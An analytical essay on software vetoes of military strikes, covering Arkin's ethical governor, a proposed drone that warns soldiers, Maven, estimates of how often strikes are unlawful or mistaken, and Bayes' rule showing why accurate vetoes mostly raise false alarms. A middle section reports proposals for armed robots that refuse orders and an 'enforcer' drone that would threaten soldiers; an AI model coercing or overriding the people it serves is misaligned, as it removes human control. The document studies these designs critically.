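# False Alarms and Routine Overrides When Machines Can Veto Military Strikes

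## What a machine veto of a strike is and what counts as an error

A machine veto is an automated check that can object to or block a proposed military strike when the strike appears unlawful or mistaken. Most of the debate over artificial intelligence in warfare concerns machines that might attack people without a human decision. With a veto, humans decide to attack, and software checks the strike at some point before it is carried out.

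Whether such a check would protect anyone depends a good deal on how people respond to its alarms. If bad strike orders are rare, most alarms will be false even when the check is accurate, and people who see mostly false alarms may learn to override all of them. To judge whether that would happen, one has to know where the check sits, how much power it has, and what counts as a false alarm.

### From nomination to approval

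A strike usually begins when an analyst or a unit nominates an object or a person as a target and provides the supporting intelligence. Other people then vet the nomination. Intelligence staff check that the target is what the nomination says it is. Military lawyers check it against the law of war (also called international humanitarian law, the treaties and customs that protect civilians, prisoners and the wounded) and against the rules of engagement, a force's own orders about when its members may fire. A commander with the right authority then approves the strike or turns it down. This process can take months for a target planned in advance, but may take minutes for one that appears during a battle.

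Military experts describe how the United States reviews targets in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. US Central Command, the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, keeps a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinize. Human reviewers check the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly send the target to be examined with computer vision software, which compares satellite images for changes. A machine veto reverses these roles, so that the machine raises the doubt and a person helps to settle it.

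Much of the American process now runs through Maven Smart System, a targeting platform that Palantir builds for the Pentagon. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the sequence. Computer vision models pick out possible targets in live drone or satellite video and draw a yellow box around each. People validate the labels. A user then selects a target, compares the available strike assets by time, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches its effects, all in one interface. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of an Iraq war cell with more than two thousand staff. The smaller cell also leaves far fewer people in a position to notice that something is wrong with a target.

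An automated check could run at any point along this path. It could screen nominations as they enter the target list, when there is plenty of time to investigate an objection but the facts may change before anyone fires. It could run during the final review or as a user orders the strike. The information is fresher then, but there is much less time to debate an objection. It could also run on the weapon itself, as in the best-known early design.

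### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed that design with funding from the US Army Research Office. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes software that sits between the part of an armed robot that selects actions and the part that carries them out. The name comes from James Watt's steam engine governor, which kept the engine within safe limits.

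The governor has four inputs: the action the robot's controller proposes, the robot's own perception of the scene, a stored set of constraints, and intelligence from a military network. For each candidate target, the perception data include a class, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a measure of how certain the classification is. Before the mission, people set a certainty threshold for each class. The robot may not attack a target if the certainty is below the threshold, but it may maneuver to get a better look.

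The software then converts this information into logical statements, for example that the target is inside the permitted zone or close to a cultural landmark. It first tests these statements against prohibitions. Some come from the law of war, which the system stores permanently, and others from the rules of engagement, which people load for each mission. If any active prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack. If none applies, the software checks for an obligation, a mission rule that requires an attack in this situation, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" in the demonstration. If no obligation applies, the governor also suppresses the attack.

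If an attack passes both tests, the software then checks whether it is proportionate. It starts with the most effective weapon and searches the positions from which the robot could release it and still neutralize the target. It discards every position that would violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the least expected harm. It then compares that harm with a table of acceptable harm at each of five levels of military necessity. The table permits no collateral damage at the lowest level and any amount at the highest. If the harm is too great, the software tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapons are left, it suppresses the attack. The robot then carries on with its mission without firing, and the system reports the violated constraint so that the robot or a human commander can plan again.

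Arkin and his coauthors ran the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario, the drone found enemy fighters at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor suppressed the attack because a cemetery counts as cultural property. In another, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings, though not necessarily the people in the taxi.

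These demonstrations show rather little about accuracy. The authors made up the weapon statistics and the table of acceptable harm, and they called it a major assumption of the research that a robot will be able to tell targets apart accurately in the fog of war. The logic runs as designed when the inputs are correct, but we can't tell from two simulated scenarios how often the governor would suppress a lawful attack, or allow an unlawful one, with the inputs of a real battlefield.

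The governor also blocks some attacks that the law allows. It blocks any attack that no mission rule requires, even if the attack violates no prohibition. Its veto therefore does not necessarily mean that the attack would be a crime.

The governor tests a robot's own proposals, and it becomes something close to a veto over human orders only when a human disagrees with it. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) asked whether an armed robot has a right, or even a responsibility, to refuse an unethical order. They answered "an unequivocal yes", reasoning that members of the armed forces must obey only lawful orders, but they also sketched a way for humans to overrule the machine.

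To make the robot fire against the governor's objection, two people have to enter separate coded authorizations, ideally the operator and the operator's immediate superior. The screen lists each constraint the attack would violate and explains why, down to the text of the law if the operator wants it, and the operator has to check off every one. The system then notifies higher authorities at once and sends a record to legal counsel in the US military and to international authorities. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, without giving any explanation.

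The proposal says it might be wise to leave out the override altogether, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing." Its designers had partly built the software that briefs operators before a mission, and had tested it with an experimenter playing a naive user. Experiments on whether such advice changes what operators decide were still under way. The proposal therefore rests on a guess that two signatures, a checklist and a report to the lawyers will make people think hard before they override.

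### A drone that warns soldiers

A more recent proposal does have the machine object to human conduct. In *Military AI*, Probasco and Jang (2025) began from the My Lai massacre of March 1968, in which American soldiers under Lieutenant William Calley killed between 175 and 500 Vietnamese villagers. A helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, saw the killing from the air, landed, and confronted Calley. Probasco and Jang imagined a drone in Thompson's place that would use computer vision to tell unarmed civilians from combatants and warn the soldiers below by text or synthetic voice. They considered such a drone plausible, but not possible when they wrote.

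Probasco and Jang were mainly interested in how much freedom the soldiers would keep. They call the drone a coach if the soldiers can ignore its warnings. If it also reports to headquarters that the local commander disregarded it, the soldiers can still do as they like but would face consequences. Thompson had told his crew to shoot the American soldiers if they fired on the villagers he was trying to rescue. A drone that made the same threat would be an enforcer, because nobody on the ground could disregard it. Probasco and Jang did not recommend building an enforcer, but they conceded that a coach may not be enough, since a commander bent on killing could ignore the drone or shoot it down.

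Unlike the governor, the drone would intervene in an attack already in progress, among frightened or furious people, with no time for anyone to review the objection.

### Flags, soft stops and hard stops

Both proposals contain several devices that differ in strength. The weakest is an advisory flag, which shows someone a doubt but lets the process continue, so nobody has to respond. The drone's text messages are advisory flags. A soft stop halts the strike until the person it interrupts chooses to go on. Arkin and colleagues proposed one for when a human is steering the robot directly. The first pull of the trigger brings up a warning, and the operator can fire only after that. A hard stop prevents the person it interrupts from proceeding at all.

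A stop can be hard for one person and soft for another. With a two-key override, an operator acting alone cannot override the stop, but an operator and a superior who agree can. Without the override, the stop would be hard for everybody. A system that errs only toward not firing can still get people killed, for instance by blocking a lawful strike on a force that is attacking a village. A soft stop avoids that danger by relying on human judgment, so it works only as long as people keep exercising that judgment.

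Neither official statements nor press reports up to December 2026 have revealed a fielded system with a binding veto over human strike orders. The closest public example is a set of advisory flags in Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Bloomberg, describes upgrades that let Maven flag anomalies in the intelligence behind a target. It adds that, according to Pentagon officials, the system does not select or remove targets independently and human commanders decide on strikes. Newer legal proposals mostly constrain machines too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that tests the actions of AI agents, including autonomous weapons, against the applicable law as the agents act. The software is not meant to stop a human commander's order. A binding veto could exist in secret, but for now its effects on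 commanders can only be predicted.

### Three kinds of bad order

A bad order here means a proposed strike that is unlawful or based on a factual mistake. There are at least three quite different kinds, and a check that catches one kind well may be useless against another.

Some orders are unlawful on their face, meaning that anyone who understands the order and the basic rules can see that it is criminal without further intelligence. Arkin and colleagues used an example from helicopter footage in which a pilot who has just wounded a man is told to kill him. The order to shoot the villagers at My Lai is another example. A machine given an honest description of the situation would need only a short list of prohibitions to object to such orders.

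Other orders are lawful in intent but aimed at the wrong target. On February 28, 2026, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and reportedly killed more than 120 children. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of Central Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. According to The Yeshiva World, US military databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, similarly writes that the site had changed but the intelligence record had not been updated. A list of prohibitions does not help in such a case. Every military lawyer knows that bombing a school is prohibited, and military experts told Semafor that Central Command would have dropped the target had anyone identified it as a school.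 A governor that used the same outdated record, with no newer view of the site to contradict it, would have found no prohibition to apply. To catch this kind of order, a veto needs information that the people giving the order lack or have overlooked.

The remaining kind is the disproportionate order, in which the target is a genuine military objective and the facts are right, but the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage the commander anticipates. The law does not specify how much civilian harm a given advantage justifies. The governor's table of five levels simply stipulates an amount, so a commander who disagrees with an objection based on that table may not be making any factual error. Reasonable military lawyers could also disagree about the same strike. This makes it harder to judge whether an objection was right for this kind of order than for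 the other two.

A strike on the wrong building is also not necessarily a violation of the law of war, which generally judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time and on whether they took feasible precautions to verify the target. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, offered a legal analysis of the Minab strike within a month of it. In November, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still examining whether the available evidence showed a breach of the law. An objection to that strike would have been right by any standard that counts factual mistakes, but if only violations of law count, whether it was right would depend on how the lawyers resolve the case.

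### The four outcomes

Once someone has decided which orders count as bad, each proposed strike falls into one of four categories. Orders that are not bad are called sound.

| | The veto objects | The veto does not object |
|---|---|---|
| Bad order | Hit (a right objection) | Miss |
| Sound order | False alarm (a wrong objection) | Correct pass |

The veto errs when it misses a bad order or raises a false alarm by objecting to a sound one. Four proportions describe how often each outcome occurs. The base rate is the share of proposed strikes that are bad orders. Sensitivity is the share of bad orders to which the veto objects. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound orders to which it objects. The positive predictive value is the share of its objections that are to bad orders.

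Suppose, using invented numbers, that a veto checks 100 proposed strikes, of which 20 are bad. It objects to 16 of the bad ones and 8 of the 80 sound ones. The base rate of bad strikes is 20 percent, the sensitivity is 80 percent (16 of 20), and the false-alarm rate is 10 percent (8 of 80). Of the 24 objections, 16 are right, so the positive predictive value is two thirds.

The remaining third of the objections is the false-alarm share, the fraction of objections that are mistaken. It is easy to confuse with the false-alarm rate, the fraction of sound orders that the veto objects to. An engineer who tests the veto on a batch of sound orders measures the rate, which here is one in ten, while a commander who receives the objections finds that one in three is mistaken. The gap between the two figures can be much larger than this, and Bayes' rule, the formula that connects them, shows how much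 it depends on the base rate.

Designers can also trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the level of suspicion at which the machine vetoes a strike. A lower threshold catches more bad orders but produces more false alarms. Requiring Arkin and colleagues' governor to be more certain that a target is a combatant has this effect, because the system then holds back from striking more combatants as well as more noncombatants.

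These quantities don't cover what happens after the machine objects. A human can override the objection unless the system allows no one to. Overriding a false alarm rightly lets a sound strike go ahead, but if the objection was a hit, the override allows a strike that the machine was right to oppose. The result is then the same as a miss, except that someone was warned.

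## How often strikes are unlawful or mistaken

Nobody appears to publish a count of bad orders. Armed forces and monitoring groups instead count strikes that kill or injure civilians, and their figures for the same war can differ by a factor of thirty. To find out whether bad orders are rare, one has to work out how many of these strikes were mistaken or unlawful.

### Two counts of one air war

The best evidence comes from the American-led coalition's war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria, which began in 2014. By the coalition's own data, 89 of its more than 14,000 airstrikes in Iraq, or about 1 in 157, had killed civilians. But in *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) surveyed strike sites themselves and found that 1 in 5 airstrikes had killed a civilian.

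In its figure, the coalition counted a strike as harmless if nobody reported victims and the video showed none. Its staff opened an assessment when a pilot or analyst saw signs of civilians in the video, or when a journalist or monitoring group made an allegation. They looked for a matching strike in the logs and reviewed the footage, but did not routinely send anyone to the site. They rejected the vast majority of outside allegations, often because the logs showed no strike at that time and place.

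Khan and Gopal started from the strikes in three areas of northern Iraq that ISIS had held: the town centers of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded neighborhood of eastern Mosul. They visited all 103 sites that aircraft had hit there while ISIS was in control, and left out damage from ground fighting. At each site they interviewed witnesses, looked for bomb fragments and traces of fighters, and compared satellite images from before and after the strike. They checked every reported death with local officials, security forces or health workers.

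The Iraqi air force had bombed the same places, so it was not always clear whose strike had done the damage. Air Force analysts compared the coordinates with the coalition's log and found 30 sites within 50 meters of a recorded strike. Six of those 30 strikes (20 percent) had killed civilians. Within 600 meters there were 65 sites, and 15 of the strikes (23 percent) had killed civilians. Thirty strikes is a small sample. If the sample is treated as random, the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent, and even 8 percent is more than ten times the official rate.

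The survey may have missed some deaths. In an interview for Airwars' *Counting the Uncounted* (2017), Khan and Gopal pointed out that they had left out western Mosul, where the fighting was worse, and that the coalition had unusually good informants in the area they studied. Families of ISIS members had fled or were in detention, so their dead children were probably missing from the count.

The sample is also biased in the other direction. All 103 sites were in towns or a city, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes presumably include many on positions and vehicles in open country, where there are fewer civilians. One in five is a good estimate for strikes on inhabited places under ISIS, but probably too high for the whole campaign. But this bias can't explain the entire gap. In downtown Qaiyara alone, the survey found that 13 of 40 airstrikes had killed a total of 43 civilians. The coalition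 had acknowledged one death in or near the town, and the Iraqi air force none.

The official rate also depends on whether it is calculated per strike or per "engagement", since one strike can include several engagements. A monthly casualty report, CENTCOM's *Combined Joint Task Force* (2017), gives 178 credible reports of civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria over the first three years. It divides them by 53,948 engagements to get 0.33 percent. Dividing by the 26,026 strikes instead gives about 0.7 percent, close to the 1 in 157 for Iraq.

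### Counts from a distance

Few investigators can go door to door during a war, so most independent figures come from groups such as Airwars, a London nonprofit that gathers local news, social media posts and military statements about each alleged strike.

*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, November 2026) used Airwars' records to compare American strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when Project Maven's computer vision, the early form of the technology now in Maven Smart System, reportedly arrived there. The figures here come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the version in The Intercept. Airwars documented 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before that date, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after. The share of strikes with reports of dead or injured civilians rose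 from roughly 1 in 7 to more than 1 in 5.

The evidence doesn't show that Maven caused this rise. Shortly before the system arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. The Pentagon also rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The shares imply about 9 harmful strikes before Maven and a little over 30 after, so the change in the rate could easily be due to chance. The two rates are more useful here than the change between them, since both are much closer to the ground survey's findings than to the coalition's figures.

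There are no newer official figures for Somalia. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that US Africa Command had announced at least 104 airstrikes in 2026 by the end of November, but that it stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

Official and independent counts can still be compared for Yemen, where the United States carried out more than 1,000 strikes on the Houthi movement in seven weeks of 2025. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports at least 30 incidents in which civilians died. The Pentagon accepted three. Those counts are equivalent to about 3 percent and 0.3 percent of the strikes, though incidents and strikes don't match one to one. One of the accepted incidents was a series of strikes on the port of Ras Isa that killed 80 people.

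The 2026 campaign in Iran was much larger. The United States and Israel together claimed to have hit about 4,000 targets in the first four days, according to an Airwars analysis reported in WDEF's *US-Israel conducted more strikes per day in Iran*. That was more than the anti-ISIS coalition hit in its first six months. By March 21, three weeks in, the US military alone reported hitting 8,000 targets.

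Over roughly the same period, Airwars documented at least 130 incidents of civilian harm, according to *The Sound of Explosions Did Not Stop* (2026), a joint report by Human Rights Activists in Iran with Airwars and the Center for Civilians in Conflict. Dividing 130 by 8,000 gives a very rough 1.6 percent. This is too high in one respect, because the incidents include harm from Israeli strikes while the 8,000 targets exclude Israel's. But Airwars must also have missed many incidents, because internet traffic in Iran had fallen to about 1 percent of normal.

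A different dataset from the same war gives a figure almost fifty times as high. HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* describes 6,324 incidents, comprising 12,798 separate attacks, that Human Rights Activists in Iran documented between February 28 and April 8. In 77 percent of the incidents, attacks harmed civilians or damaged civilian objects. A broken shop front is enough for an incident to count, and the group could include only attacks that somebody had reported and a second source had confirmed. Attacks on remote missile sites probably generate fewer such reports. The 77 percent therefore applies only to incidents in the dataset and is not an estimate of the share of all strikes that went wrong.

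### Harm, mistakes and crimes

None of these figures is a base rate of bad orders yet, because not every strike that kills civilians results from a bad order, and some bad orders kill no civilians.

The law of war permits attacks that the commander expects to kill civilians, provided that the target is military and the attack is neither indiscriminate nor disproportionate, so such a strike may be neither unlawful nor mistaken. Civilians can also die by accident after a sound order, for example when a car drives into the target area after the aircraft has released its bomb. The coalition attributed most of the deaths it acknowledged to such accidents. In five cases it confirmed in October 2017, it concluded that the decision to strike had "complied with the law of armed conflict", according to Boise State Public Radio (2017). The coalition was judging its own conduct, but its conclusion could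 be correct.

Other bad orders don't appear in counts of civilian deaths. An order to bomb the wrong house is mistaken even if the family is away and nobody dies. Killing an enemy who has surrendered is also left out because the victim is not a civilian, though the order was criminal.

Khan and Gopal are almost alone in estimating how much of the harm comes from misidentification (taking a civilian person or object for a military one). For each deadly strike, they tried to work out what the coalition had been aiming at. In about a third of cases an ISIS target was close by, so the dead were probably bystanders. In about half, they could find no ISIS target in the vicinity. One family near the Qaiyara rail yard died because an informant had seen a mortar under some trees there and passed on the coordinates, but ISIS had moved the mortar by the time the coalition acted.

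If half of the deadly strikes were misidentifications, about 10 percent of all strikes in the survey killed civilians by mistake. The true share of mistaken strikes could be lower, because some targets may have left no trace by the time two journalists arrived. It could also be higher, because the 10 percent excludes mistakes that killed nobody.

Other investigations also describe misidentification as common, but do not measure its share. The New York Times' *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* draws on more than 1,300 confidential Pentagon casualty assessments and describes deeply flawed intelligence and rushed targeting. None of the deadly failures it highlights led to a finding of wrongdoing. In Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026), Khan said the misidentification of civilians was also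 one of the biggest problems in the Iran campaign.

The share of strikes that are unlawful is even harder to estimate. The Pentagon's investigators seldom find violations, perhaps because there are few and perhaps because they are investigating their own institution. Outside bodies find more, but they examine the worst cases, so their findings can't supply a rate. In September 2026, a United Nations fact-finding mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Iran. The strikes at issue were those on the school in Minab and a sports center in Lamerd, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Two strikes out of 8,000 would be 0.025 percent, but that figure counts only the cases the mission pursued, and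 the mission did not search the rest.

The share of strikes that are unlawful also depends on which body of law one applies. The same mission had declared in March that the American and Israeli attacks as a whole were contrary to the UN Charter, as TimesLIVE (2026) reported. The Charter governs whether a state may use force, while the law of war governs how it fights. A veto that enforced the mission's reading of the Charter would have objected to every American and Israeli strike of the campaign, since the base rate of unlawful strikes would have been 100 percent. The designs proposed so far test individual attacks against the law of war and the rules of engagement, and the estimates below assume a veto that does the same.

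### What vetting removes

These counts cover only strikes that took place, whose orders had already passed whatever review the military gave them. They therefore indicate the mix of orders that would reach a veto at the very end of the process. The mix would be different for a veto that screened target nominations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts nominate 1,000 targets and that 50 of them are bad, a base rate of 5 percent. Human reviewers then reject 40 of the bad nominations and 95 of the sound ones. That leaves 10 bad orders among 865, or about 1.2 percent. In general, if *b* is the base rate before vetting, *m* the share of bad orders that pass and *s* the share of sound orders that pass, the base rate after vetting is

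*bm* / (*bm* + (1 − *b*)*s*).

Here *b* is 5 percent, *m* is 20 percent and *s* is 90 percent. When human reviewers are better at telling bad orders from sound ones, bad orders make up a smaller share of those that reach the machine. The bad orders that do reach it are also the ones that people found most convincing.

In September 2015, for example, the coalition bombed the neighboring homes of Basim Razzo and his brother in Mosul and killed four members of the family. It had filmed the houses with drones and classified them as an ISIS headquarters, a type of target that has to meet one of the highest standards of evidence. Khan and Gopal called this the best case for the coalition because its analysts had weeks to plan the strike, but every reviewer had accepted the misidentification.

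The base rate should rise again when vetting weakens, and some evidence suggests that it does. In December 2016, the coalition let more commanders near the front call in airstrikes. Gopal told Airwars that the number of harmful cases he and Khan documented in eastern Mosul changed "like night and day" within about 15 days, before the battle for the west of the city had begun. This is one researcher's observation, without published rates for the two periods, and the battle was intensifying at the time. The type of fighting also matters. CENTCOM put the coalition's own rate of credible reports at 0.37 percent of engagements in Mosul in the first months of the battle, compared with 0.24 percent for the whole campaign.

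Speed probably has a similar effect. Human Rights Activists in Iran and its coauthors argue that a very high tempo leaves less time to identify targets, estimate harm to civilians and learn from earlier errors. This is plausible, but the Iranian figures are too rough to test it.

### Unlawful aims

So far the bad orders have mostly been mistakes by forces that meant to hit military targets. A command can also deliberately order attacks on unlawful targets, and then the base rate of bad orders can jump within a day.

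If a share *q* of all strikes serves an unlawful aim, and the rest are bad at the ordinary rate *b*, the base rate is *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*. With an ordinary rate of 1 percent, a command that devotes a fifth of its strikes to an unlawful aim has a base rate of about 21 percent. Human vetting may do little to lower this, because the reviewers answer to the same command.

Public statements during the Iran campaign give reason to worry about unlawful orders. President Trump threatened to "hit and obliterate" Iranian power plants, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said enemy fighters would receive no quarter, meaning American forces would not spare those who surrendered. Human Rights Activists in Iran and its coauthors judged that carrying out Trump's threat would likely violate the law of war, and that denying quarter is unlawful under the Pentagon's own manual. Neither statement shows how many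 such orders were given. The group verified damage to 173 electricity sites by early April, but some power stations supply military facilities and can be lawful targets.

Such orders have sometimes been the norm. As Gopal noted, the United States deliberately targeted civilians in the Second World War, as in the firebombing of Tokyo. By today's rules, nearly every order in such a raid would be bad. The recent American strikes on boats that allegedly carry drug traffickers are a contested case. If critics are right that the people on board are criminal suspects and not combatants, almost all of those orders were unlawful. If the government is right, perhaps very few were. In a campaign like this, the base rate of bad orders depends almost entirely on one legal judgment, not on how often errors occur.

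### Three base rates

These figures support a range rather than a single estimate. A simple way to estimate the rate of bad orders is to halve each rate of civilian harm, assuming that about half of harmful strikes are misidentifications, as in Khan and Gopal's survey. This method is crude because it applies a proportion from one part of Iraq to other places, and it leaves out mistakes that hurt no civilians and unlawful strikes on correctly identified targets. But an error of a factor of two or three matters little when the rates themselves differ so widely.

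Halving the official rates gives about 0.17 percent of engagements for the anti-ISIS coalition and 0.15 percent of strikes for Yemen. Halving the rates from remote monitoring gives about 0.8 percent for Iran and 1.5 percent for Yemen. To the nearest power of ten, the halved rates are 0.1 percent from official figures and 1 percent from remote monitoring. The ground survey gives 10 percent, and the Somalia figures would give between 7 and 10 percent.

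From here on, the high figure is 20 percent. It happens to equal the share of strikes in the ground survey that killed civilians, but the survey does not show that 20 percent of the orders were bad. That would be true only if mistakes that killed nobody were about as common as mistakes that killed someone. The figure more clearly fits a command that has adopted an unlawful aim for about a fifth of its strikes. The last column of the table applies each rate to 1,000 strikes a day, which is about how many targets the United States and Israel claimed to be hitting daily when the Iran campaign began.

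| Base rate | What it represents | Bad orders per day at 1,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | A veto at the final check of a well-vetted campaign, if official casualty figures are about right | 1 |
| 1% | The same position, if remote monitoring is closer to the truth | 10 |
| 20% | A command that pursues an unlawful aim in about a fifth of its strikes, or one with very poor intelligence | 200 |

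Bad orders are rare in the first two rows, and a force that tries to obey the law probably falls in or near one of those rows over its whole campaign. For strikes on towns, the only systematic ground survey points to a rate of bad orders several times higher than 1 percent, so the premise that bad orders are rare is least secure where most civilians live.

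## Why accurate vetoes still produce mostly false alarms

Suppose an armed force installs a veto system that blocks 90 percent of bad orders and 5 percent of sound ones. These invented figures would be respectable for a medical test. But if 1 percent of proposed strikes are bad, roughly the rate that remote monitoring of civilian harm suggests, about 85 percent of the orders it blocks will be sound.

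### Ten thousand strikes

The arithmetic is easiest to follow as counts of whole strikes. People make fewer mistakes with such problems when they see the counts in a tree diagram, according to *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*.

Of 10,000 proposed strikes, 100 are bad and 9,900 are sound. The machine vetoes 90 of the bad strikes and misses 10. It also vetoes 5 percent of the sound ones, which is 495. Of the 585 vetoes in total, only 90, or about 15 percent, are correct. Most are false alarms because there are 99 sound strikes for every bad one, so even 5 percent of the sound strikes is far more than 90 percent of the bad ones.

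At 1,000 strikes a day, the pace claimed for the first days of the Iran campaign, the staff would see 58 or 59 objections daily, of which about nine would be right.

The veto still mostly works as intended. Of the 9,415 strikes it allows, 10 are bad, or about 1 in 940, compared with 1 in 100 without the veto. If every objection stopped a strike, the force would carry out 90% fewer bad strikes but would also lose 495 sound ones.

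### Bayes' rule

The general formula needs three quantities: the base rate *b*, the sensitivity *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*. A proposed strike is bad and draws an objection with probability *bh*. It is sound and draws an objection with probability (1 − *b*)*f*. Every objection falls into one of these two groups, so the share of objections that are right is

positive predictive value = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

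This is Bayes' rule applied to alarms. With *b* = 0.01, *h* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, it gives 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15 percent again.

The rule can also be written in odds, which separates the veto's accuracy from the share of bad orders among those it checks. Before the veto runs, the odds that a given strike is bad are 1 to 99. An objection multiplies those odds by *h*/*f*, which is 18 here, so they become 18 to 99. An objection is therefore strong evidence, since it makes a bad order about 15 times as likely as before, but bad orders are so rare that a flagged order is still unlikely to be bad.

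The same veto gives very different results at other base rates. The table also includes a base rate of 10 percent, the rough estimate from the ground survey of airstrikes on Iraqi towns.

| Base rate | Bad orders in 10,000 | Right objections | Wrong objections | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 450 | 67% |
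| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |

At a base rate of 20 percent, the figure for a command with an unlawful aim, a commander who dismissed the objections as false alarms would be wrong more than four times in five. This veto's right and wrong objections are equally common at a base rate of 1 in 19, or about 5.3 percent, and it produces mostly false alarms only when the base rate is below that. It's fairly safe to assume a lower rate for a whole campaign by a force that tries to obey the law, but doubtful for strikes on towns.

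The total number of objections is a poor guide to the base rate of bad orders. If that rate rises tenfold, the total rises only from about 509 to 585, because most objections are false alarms in both cases. Someone has to investigate the objections to tell the two cases apart.

The table also uses the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate for the veto in every row, though these would probably vary. Where bad orders are rare because human reviewers have removed the obvious ones, a machine using similar evidence will probably catch fewer than 90 percent of the rest. In a campaign with an openly unlawful aim, many bad orders would be easy to recognize. The real contrast between the top and bottom rows could therefore be greater than the table shows.

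### The base-rate fallacy

The probability that a machine objects to a bad order is different from the probability that an order it objects to is bad. The second probability also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all orders that are bad. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore this share and assume that if a machine catches 90 percent of bad orders, 90 percent of its objections are correct.

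Meehl and Rosen (1955) gave an early and influential warning about this problem in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*. They were writing about psychological tests, which clinicians used to classify patients and predict how they would fare. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, Meehl and Rosen had noticed that their colleagues tended to equate a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. They also complained that published reports on tests "virtually never" gave the base rates, so readers couldn't tell whether a test was useful.

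People still neglect base rates despite warnings about the error. *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* presents a well-known problem, adapted from a study by Eddy, in which 1 percent of women screened have breast cancer. The mammogram detects 80 percent of cancers and gives a false alarm for 9.6 percent of healthy women. A woman with a positive result has only a 7.8 percent chance of having cancer, but even physicians often fail to work this out. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies in clinical practice* found that many surgeons also neglected base rates to some degree. In one of its scenarios, a patient has a 5 percent chance of a broken wrist bone, and a positive scan raises this to only about 15 percent.

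None of these studies tested military officers, but there is little reason to expect officers to do better. An officer who hears that a veto is "90 percent accurate" may at first trust it far too much. After a few weeks of checking its objections, the same officer may conclude that the vendor lied, even though the veto performs as described.

Meehl and Rosen held that a diagnostic device should produce more correct decisions than one could make from the base rate alone. The veto fails this test. If 1 percent of 10,000 orders are bad, someone who treats every order as sound makes 9,900 correct decisions. Someone who obeys the veto makes 9,495, because its 495 false alarms outnumber the 90 bad orders it stops. In general, obeying a veto increases the number of correct decisions only if more than half of its objections are right.

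By this standard, the force should switch the veto off, but the standard counts a needlessly cancelled strike and a bombed school as equal errors. We first consider how hard it would be to build a veto that meets the standard, and then the costs of the two errors.

### How low the false-alarm rate must be

Half of the objections are right when *bh* equals (1 − *b*)*f*, so the highest acceptable false-alarm rate is

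*f* = *hb* / (1 − *b*).

For half of all vetoes to be correct when 1 percent of orders are bad, the false alarm rate *f* has to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent, assuming the veto still catches 90 percent of bad orders. When only 0.1 percent of orders are bad, *f* has to fall to about 0.09 percent, or fewer than one false alarm in a thousand sound orders.

Improving the sensitivity hardly helps. If the system caught every bad order but its false-alarm rate stayed at 5 percent, 17 percent of its vetoes would be correct, up from 15 percent. Halving the false-alarm rate instead would raise the share to 27 percent.

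Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, reached the same conclusion about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen workstations and users, where the computers write about a million log records a day. An average intrusion affects about ten records, so grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, of which perhaps two are intrusions.

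If the software detects both intrusions and raises a false alarm for one in 100,000 harmless events, it will produce about one false alarm a day, and two thirds of its alarms will be correct. If the false-alarm rate is one in 1,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 percent of its alarms will be correct. The detection rate matters much less. At the lower false-alarm rate, cutting detection from 100 to 70 percent reduces the share of correct alarms only from 66 to 58 percent.

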